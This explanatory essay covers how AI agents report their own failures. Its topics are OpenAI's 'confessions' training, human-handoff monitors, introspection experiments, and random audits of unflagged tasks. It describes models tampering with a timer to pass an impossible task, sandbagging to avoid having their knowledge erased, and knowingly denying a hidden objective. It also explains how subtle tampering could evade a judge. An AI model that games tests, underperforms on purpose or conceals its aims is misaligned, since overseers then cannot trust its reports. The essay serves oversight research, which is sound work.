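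GPT-5.2-Codex put its chances of success at 73%, so it would expect to gain 46 cents from such a contract and would take it. At its true success rate of 35%, it would lose 30 cents on average. An outsider with a record of past results can correct the estimate without the agent's help, and Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical rescaling brought GPT's estimates within about one percentage point of its actual success rates. But the rescaled estimates would nearly all be close to 35%, because the originals barely separated good repairs from bad. The agent would then decline almost every contract and earn nothing, which is better than losing 30 cents. Rescaling can't identify which tasks the agent can do, and the agent would need to know that to make a profit.

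Giving up part-way is harder to judge than declining at the start, because the agent has usually done some useful work by then. An agent that asks for help doesn't have to choose between quitting and carrying on, provided that somebody answers. In its shortest vending run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for help repeatedly and in capital letters, but nobody in the simulation could tell it to check the storeroom again. The simulation sent the same automatic reminder to continue whether the agent was stuck or just slow.

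### A monitor that hands the task to a person

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a second, smaller agent that watches the first and calls in a person. It follows fixed rules and steps in if the first agent calls the same tool with the same inputs more than, say, three times, if a step takes unusually long, or if the task looks too complex or ambiguous. It then stops the work and gives the user the original request, any partial results, the full log and a summary of what went wrong.

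Xu compared a prototype with an agent that had no monitor:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 517 |
| Successes | 388 (75.8%) | 432 (83.6%) |
| Failures | 124 | 85 |
| Tasks handed to a person | 0 | 3 |
| Average time per run | 0.00001 seconds | 0.00012 seconds |

Xu credits the monitor with raising the success rate by 7.8 percentage points and reports that runs with it took 12.3 times as long. The results don't support the first claim. The monitor handed over only three tasks, one of which succeeded, and even if all three had, the success rate would have risen by just 0.6 points. A 7.8-point gap would arise by chance only about once in 500 tries, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way.

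The overhead figure is not much use either. No language model can answer in a hundred-thousandth of a second, so the prototype must have been running simulated tasks. In absolute terms, the monitor added about a ninth of a millisecond, which would be negligible in a real agent's run of several minutes. The larger burden of such a system is the time of the person who takes over, which the experiment did not measure.

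The design is still worth comparing with plain limits, and the vending runs allow this. In the o3-mini run, the cap of 2,000 messages stopped the agent only after it had wasted about 1,300 of them. The budget limit was even looser, because an agent that buys nothing can pay $2 a day out of $500 for 250 days. The longest-lasting of the main models, o3-mini, reached only day 222 before its messages ran out.

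Xu's repetition rule would also have missed some of the worst cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded its demands each time, and o3-mini had stopped making tool calls, so it could not repeat one.

A rule that tracked progress would have worked much better. If the surrounding program had alerted a person after 20 messages without a working tool call, it would have prevented nearly all of o3-mini's 1,300 messages. A second rule could raise an alarm after two weeks without a sale, which allows time for an ordinary delivery to arrive. Both rules need only a counter, so they cost almost nothing to run, while a full simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in model fees. Neither rule would catch an agent that sells steadily at a loss, so the budget limit is still needed.

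The person who takes over also needs accurate information. In the Sonnet run, a summary based on the agent's own account would have described a criminal theft of $2 a day, but the delivery e-mail and the contents of the storeroom would have shown that the goods had arrived.

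## Training models to report their own failures

Developers can try to train an agent to give the person who takes over an accurate account of what went wrong. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for this. After answering a request, the model writes a report, called a *confession*, on whether its answer followed the instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the work as an early proof of concept that used a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

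### How OpenAI trained the reports

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a language model's answer has to combine correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and more, and the model may learn to write answers that only look good to whatever does the scoring. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A sentence such as "I couldn't do the last part" may lower the score, so the answer is a poor place to look for admissions of failure. Joglekar and colleagues gave the report its own reward:

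1. The model receives a task and writes an answer as usual.
2. A message in the developer's name asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed. It gives evidence on whether the answer followed each one, and adds anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate judge model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the doubts are covered.
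5. Training adjusts the model to write reports that score higher. The score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* says that the researchers used 25% of the training examples to reward the model for accurately admitting its failures, and kept these apart from the examples that trained its answers. A model that has cheated on a task therefore loses no reward by admitting it.

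In one test, the user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its report, the model then marked the instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

The judge in step 4 doesn't know for certain whether the answer followed the instructions. This makes the method usable on ordinary tasks, where this information is often missing. OpenAI observes that developers who had this information could penalise the violation directly. But a judge may accept a report that is plausible but wrong.

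### How many failures the reports missed

Joglekar and colleagues tested the model on 12 sets of tasks that differed from its training and tended to provoke bad behaviour. One task required a program that ran in essentially no time, which is impossible, and the model passed by tampering with the timer. In another, described in VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, the model learned that its knowledge would be erased if it scored above 50%. It deliberately got half the answers wrong, a tactic called *sandbagging*, and then reported that it had "sabotaged half of them".

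OpenAI's main figure is a 4.4% rate of missed failures, averaged over the tests. This rate is a share of all runs, including those where nothing went wrong, so it will be low on any test where the model rarely fails, even if the model almost never admits a failure. In a personal blog post, *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, Mitra (2026) lists the results of eight of the tests. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

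| Test | Runs with a failure | Failures confessed | Unconfessed failures, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 89.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Sandbagging | 14.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks (users talking the model out of its rules) | 19.7% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| Facts about people | 38.0% | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| General knowledge | 50.2% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 17.1% | 80.4% | 3.4% |
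| Secretly breaking a rule | 13.7% | 62.8% | 5.1% |
| Following ordinary instructions | 4.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

Under ordinary instructions, the model left more than three-quarters of its failures out of its reports, but the test result was still better than the 4.4% average. Mitra puts the average share of failures confessed at 74%, so the reports missed about one in four on average.

False alarms were common on questions likely to cause *hallucination*, the confident invention of facts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* combines five tests of this kind. The model was right and reported no failure in 42.2% of runs, hallucinated and confessed in 39.2%, and confessed to a hallucination that had not happened in 11%. The article gives 2.9% for hallucinations the model did not confess, but the four shares then add up to only 95.3%. The 2.9% should be 7.6%, which also fits the table better. On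 these figures, the model confessed to about 84% of its hallucinations. It also wrongly confessed after about one in five correct answers, so a user who discarded every answer with a confession would lose many good ones.

### Whether admitting a failure pays

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its report. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on average. Suppose a false report also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge. An honest report may well convince the judge more often than that, because the model can show exactly how the trick worked, which is much easier than solving the problem. An honest report would then earn more reward on average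 than a false one, even though the judge is no harder to fool than the tests.

In an experiment that supports this, Joglekar and colleagues trained a model's answers and reports against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model got better at fooling the judge in its answers, with tricks like the chef's false word counts, but its reports became more accurate. By the end, it reported nearly all its failures.

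The argument depends on the judge understanding the admission. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues imagined a model that has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains what it did, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking the report down. Training would then favour silence, which succeeds 99.9% of the time, over admission, which succeeds 95% of the time. Barak and colleagues replied that they were adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering and exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model. In the commenter's example, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward to make admission the better strategy. Such penalties seem feasible for crude cheating, which is far more likely to be detected, but less so for failures that no judge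 ever notices.

Another commenter raises a worry that is harder to answer, which is that a model could learn to report whatever a human reader would say about its answer. Such reports would satisfy the judge by covering all the failures people can spot, but would omit the rest, so a test based on human judgement could not distinguish them from honest reports.

It is also unclear how much honesty the training added. In a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared reports before and after training. Training made little difference when nothing had gone wrong, but it made the model much more likely to state that bad behaviour broke an instruction, when before it had often said it was unsure. That is a useful gain, but it could come from more thorough checking rather than greater honesty, since the tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but little reason to lie about it afterwards.

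Results also depend on what counts as a confession. The model appeared to get worse at reporting sandbagging in the newer run, but this was mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without adding that it had done so to avoid a high score. A supervisor could still have learned from those admissions that the answers were unreliable.

### What the introspection experiments measured

When a model reports on its own answer, it can rely on the answer's text, which any reader can also check. A stronger claim is that a model can observe its own internal activity. Conversation alone cannot establish this, because a model trained on human writing can describe inner states convincingly whether or not it observes any. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which the researchers planted a concept in the model's internal activity,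 so they knew what the model should report.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called its *activations*. Researchers can find a pattern in them that corresponds to a concept, for instance by comparing the activations for text in capitals with those for the same text in ordinary type. Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" by adding such patterns to their activations. He then did this in some trials but not in others, while the models were running, and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought.

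Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, it detected the "all caps" pattern before it had written anything about capitals, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own odd text. But an online summary of the paper puts the strongest model's success rate at only about 20% of trials. Lindsey also warned that some details, such as Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishment prompted by the question.

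Later work has confirmed part of this. For *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers told open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, that half the trials would contain an injection. Macar, one of the two lead authors, reports modest detection rates and no false alarms. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, lacked the ability. It appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models, which could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept. Detecting an anomaly and diagnosing it were separate abilities in these models, as they were in the Cruise car.

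Suppose 50 of 100 trials contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. It reports 10 injections, all real. Of the 90 trials in which it reports none, 40 contain one, so its negative reports are wrong 44% of the time. A supervisor who wants to know whether a task has gone wrong depends mainly on the negative reports.

Ordinary failures also differ from planted concepts. In the experiment, researchers tell the model what to look for and insert an artificial disturbance for it to find. A false belief about a delivery date causes no such disturbance, because the model uses it like any true belief. Even perfect introspection would not reveal the mistake, because a model that reports being confident of a wrong date has described its own state accurately.

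### Why a report can be wrong

When a model's report is wrong, the model may be unable to tell that it has failed, its training may have favoured reassuring answers, or it may have the correct information and report something else. The last case is a *knowing* misreport, which here implies nothing about conscious experience. The three cases need different remedies, even though a supervisor may see the same sentence, "All tests passed", in each.

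The confessions themselves provide the best evidence that models are sometimes unable to report their failures. Joglekar and colleagues attributed almost all the missed failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognised its mistake. According to Mitra, training did not improve results on hallucinations about people and general knowledge, and may have made them slightly worse. The researchers reason that a model that gets a fact wrong will probably get it wrong again in the report. Rewarding honesty doesn't remove this shared error, which also kept KataGo confident while it was losing.

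A model that cannot identify its own faults can also confess to ones it does not have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested three ways of asking 14 models about quirks implanted in them. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording. A control model with no implanted quirk still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, whose details depended largely on the question. Repeatedly asking a model about a hidden fault may therefore produce a false confession.

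Training can push a model towards reassuring answers even when there is no confusion and no intention to deceive. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while honestly answering "I don't know" scores zero. OpenAI acknowledges that some training data has rewarded confident guesses in this way. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards based on automatic checks teach a model to make claims it cannot support. It offers a way to test a reward for this problem before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, programming and school mathematics, so the results may not hold for large models or open-ended work.

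A simple way to look for such a habit is to ask the model directly to report problems. Guo and colleagues (2026) found that this instruction reduced deceptive reports after a tool had failed. If an instruction changes the report, the model could presumably tell that something was wrong. The form of the report may matter less. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), which cites Guo and colleagues, found that when a model filled in a structured record alongside its answer, the record mirrored the prose.

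Training can also make a model too ready to admit fault. *hacktrace* (2026) trained programming models with a penalty for cheating, basing the penalty on either a detector trained on behaviour or the model's own reports. On a comparable setting, both methods reduced cheating to about 1%. But the penalty based on self-reports deducted an average of 0.6 reward units from honest solutions that passed the tests, compared with about 0.01 for the detector. By the end of longer training, the self-report deduction had risen to 0.75. In OpenAI's design, by contrast, a confession never lowers the reward for the answer. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could make confessions less effective, since it would also select for models that misbehave and hide it.

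The clearest evidence that models knowingly misreport comes from Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*. They instructed GPT-4.1 to pursue a second objective alongside the user's task and keep it secret. In one case, the model had to book only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. When asked directly, it always denied having a hidden objective.

They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. It gave a wrong answer in half of them, and always answered truthfully when asked whether its previous reply was correct. None of the exchanges involved a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted to a hidden objective when it had one, and made false admissions in at most 1% of the runs without one. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The exchanges could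 not have taught the model what its objective was, so it already had that information when it denied having an objective.

The experiment shows that honesty training can work against deliberate concealment, but not how often concealment arises by itself, because Li and colleagues told the model to conceal its objective. After the training, the model could still carry out the hidden objective as well as before. Asking it whether its behaviour was harmful worked less well than asking about its objectives. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training had made it reluctant to call itself "harmful" or "unsafe". If so, the same model can misreport both knowingly and out of trained habit.

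### Checking reports at random

A supervisor can find out how many failures the reports miss without knowing which cause is responsible. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and fails at 100 of them. It flags 90 of the failures and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 successes. That leaves 865 unflagged tasks, 10 of which are failures.

People check all 135 flagged tasks and 200 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The random audit finds about 2 failures on average (200 × 10/865). Together, the 335 checks find about 92 of the 100 failures, compared with about 34 if people chose all 335 tasks at random without using the reports.

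Suppose the reports get worse, perhaps because somebody has started rewarding agents for raising fewer flags. The agent still fails at 100 tasks but flags only 50 of them.

| | Reports as before | After the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Successes flagged by mistake | 45 | 45 |
| Unflagged tasks | 865 | 905 |
| Failures among the unflagged tasks | 10 | 50 |
| Failures that an audit of 200 finds on average | 2.3 | 11.0 |

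Without the audit, the supervisor would see the number of flags fall from 135 to 95 and might well conclude that the agent had improved, when the audit shows it had got worse. A rule that raises an alarm when the audit finds six or more failures would give a false alarm in about 1% of runs with 10 hidden failures and miss the decline in about 2% of runs with 50.

Smaller declines are harder to detect. With 20 hidden failures, an audit finds six or more only about 30% of the time, so the supervisor would have to combine results from several runs. A single audit also gives only a rough estimate of the total. Finding 2 failures is compatible with as many as 28 among the 865 unflagged tasks. If even one hidden failure could be disastrous, auditing a sample afterwards is not enough.

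An audit of unflagged tasks measures the failures a model missed, which its flags cannot reveal. AlphaGo Zero's designers used the same idea to measure false alarms, by having the program play on after it would have resigned.

### Why the audit needs its own test

An auditor who asked the agent again whether the 200 tasks had gone well would probably learn nothing, because the agent has already reported that they had. Asking a second copy of the model is only slightly better if it makes the same mistakes. If the copy overlooks nine in ten of the failures that the agent missed, the audit would find, on average, about 0.2 failures in the healthy run and 1.1 after the decline. A supervisor who expected about 2 from a sound system would be reassured to see 1.1, although half the failures were now going unreported.

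The audit therefore needs evidence that the agent did not produce and cannot alter. For a program, that could be tests the agent never saw, run on a computer it cannot change. For a vending business, it could be the bank statement and a check of the storeroom. A human expert can judge an essay or a medical summary, but should form an opinion before reading the agent's report. The audit covers only a sample, so each test can be expensive. This partly addresses the lack of true labels that OpenAI describes, although some outcomes, such as the quality of a ten-year plan, cannot be tested in time.

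The auditor should also choose the sample after the agent has finished its work and its report. An agent that can predict which tasks will be checked could do those well and neglect the others. Training could produce this pattern without any intent on the agent's part if the audited tasks all look alike and the results feed back into the reward. The auditor should also sample more heavily among tasks where a hidden failure would do the most damage, and correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.

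### Controls that work without a report

Barak and colleagues point out that a confession comes after the answer, so it can reveal misconduct but not prevent it. If an agent has already sent a payment, an honest report may help the owner recover the money, but a spending limit could have stopped the payment. Mitra suggests requesting a report before the agent takes a risky action. That would help when the agent recognises the danger, but the spending limit has to apply whatever the report contains.

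A sensible rule is that reports can add checks but never remove them. A flag can send a task to a person or pause an agent that is in a safe state. A clean report should not raise a spending limit, extend a timeout or exempt a task from the audit. Under this rule, a false alarm still takes up somebody's time, but a missed failure leaves the supervisor no worse off than with no report.

Some researchers want to separate the reporter from the model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter into an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that developers switch on only for the report. Training the adapter cannot change how the main model behaves, whereas OpenAI's method trains the same network for both jobs. But the reporter still depends on the main model's knowledge, so it may well repeat that model's factual mistakes.

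Other monitors look at what the model produces while working towards its answer, such as the *chain of thought*, the working text that many models write first. Barak and colleagues found that in many of their tests a monitor did worse with the confession than with this text, though the tests measured the influence of hints and biases more than wrongdoing. They also note that a confession follows a fixed form and may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which the working text may happen to mention.

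Mitra recommends *probes*, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's activations, for the failures that confessions miss. He cites research by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But these results concern deliberate deception, which the confessions already caught fairly often. The confessions miss mistakes that the model does not recognise, and Mitra concedes that examples of these are much harder to collect for training a probe. Someone must first establish, without the model's help, which of its confident answers were wrong.
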